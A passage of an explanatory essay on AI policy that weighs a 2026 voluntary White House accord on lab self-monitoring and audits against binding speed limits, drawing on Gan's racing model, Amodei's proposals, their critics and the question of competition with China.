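On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the four layers of control each company promised: systems that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks those systems, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the results. The companies also agreed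 to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised it as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because it leaves every lab free to choose how much compute to spend on capabilities research. A lab that moves faster still improves its odds of winning the market and still bears only part of the danger it creates, so racing labs in the model keep spending half their compute on capabilities.

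The audits could still reduce risk by making labs do more safety work, but Gan calculates that this would achieve much less than a common limit on speed. Even if all three labs raised safety's share of compute to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would be 54%. Adding the speed limit would cut it to about 4%. Writing the four layers into law would still let each lab set its own pace.

A defender of the accord could reply that Gan's model doesn't measure how well monitoring works, so it leaves out what audits do best, which is catching a dangerous model in time. Outside evaluators could also make a later speed limit possible. Labs are unlikely to accept one unless they can tell whether their rivals are cheating, and Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the step that makes promises about pace verifiable. The accord might therefore be a useful start even if Gan is right that it won't slow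 anyone down by itself.

A binding limit would change the argument about splits more than any merger would. In Gan's model, several labs under a common rule go as slowly as a lone lab and run the same 6% risk, so a split would do no harm. In November 2026, Amodei proposed one such limit, a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor.

Amodei's critics see a danger of concentrated power here too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies and protect incumbents such as Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei offers no way to control the officials who would hold the off switch, according to Freedom Bunker. Supporters of a limit can reply that it need not apply to small companies, and that even large firms may have respectable reasons to want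 one. Bueno de Mesquita points out in the UChicago Harris article that common constraints relieve the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety.

### Do foreign rivals make all this pointless?

The most common objection to merging or restraining American labs is that China would overtake them. Alberto recounts that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's government-run newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

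The objection is too strong if taken literally. If American labs are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, they could all slow down by several months and still be first. Competition among the American labs prevents them from using that time, because a lab that waits six months on its own loses its place to another American company long before a Chinese one catches up. Chinese labs also learn from American models, so slower progress in America would slow Chinese labs too.

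But those months may not be enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but the lead he describes is shorter than that. To get that much time, the United States would have to lengthen its lead or reach an agreement with China. Amodei wants to lengthen the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and by protecting models against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants governments to try to reach an agreement, as far as they can verify that each side complies.

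Foreign rivals therefore limit what an undivided OpenAI could have gained from caution, but don't eliminate it. Domestic rivals limit it more. With Google only a few months behind, OpenAI could have waited perhaps a few months before losing its lead, whether or not Anthropic existed.
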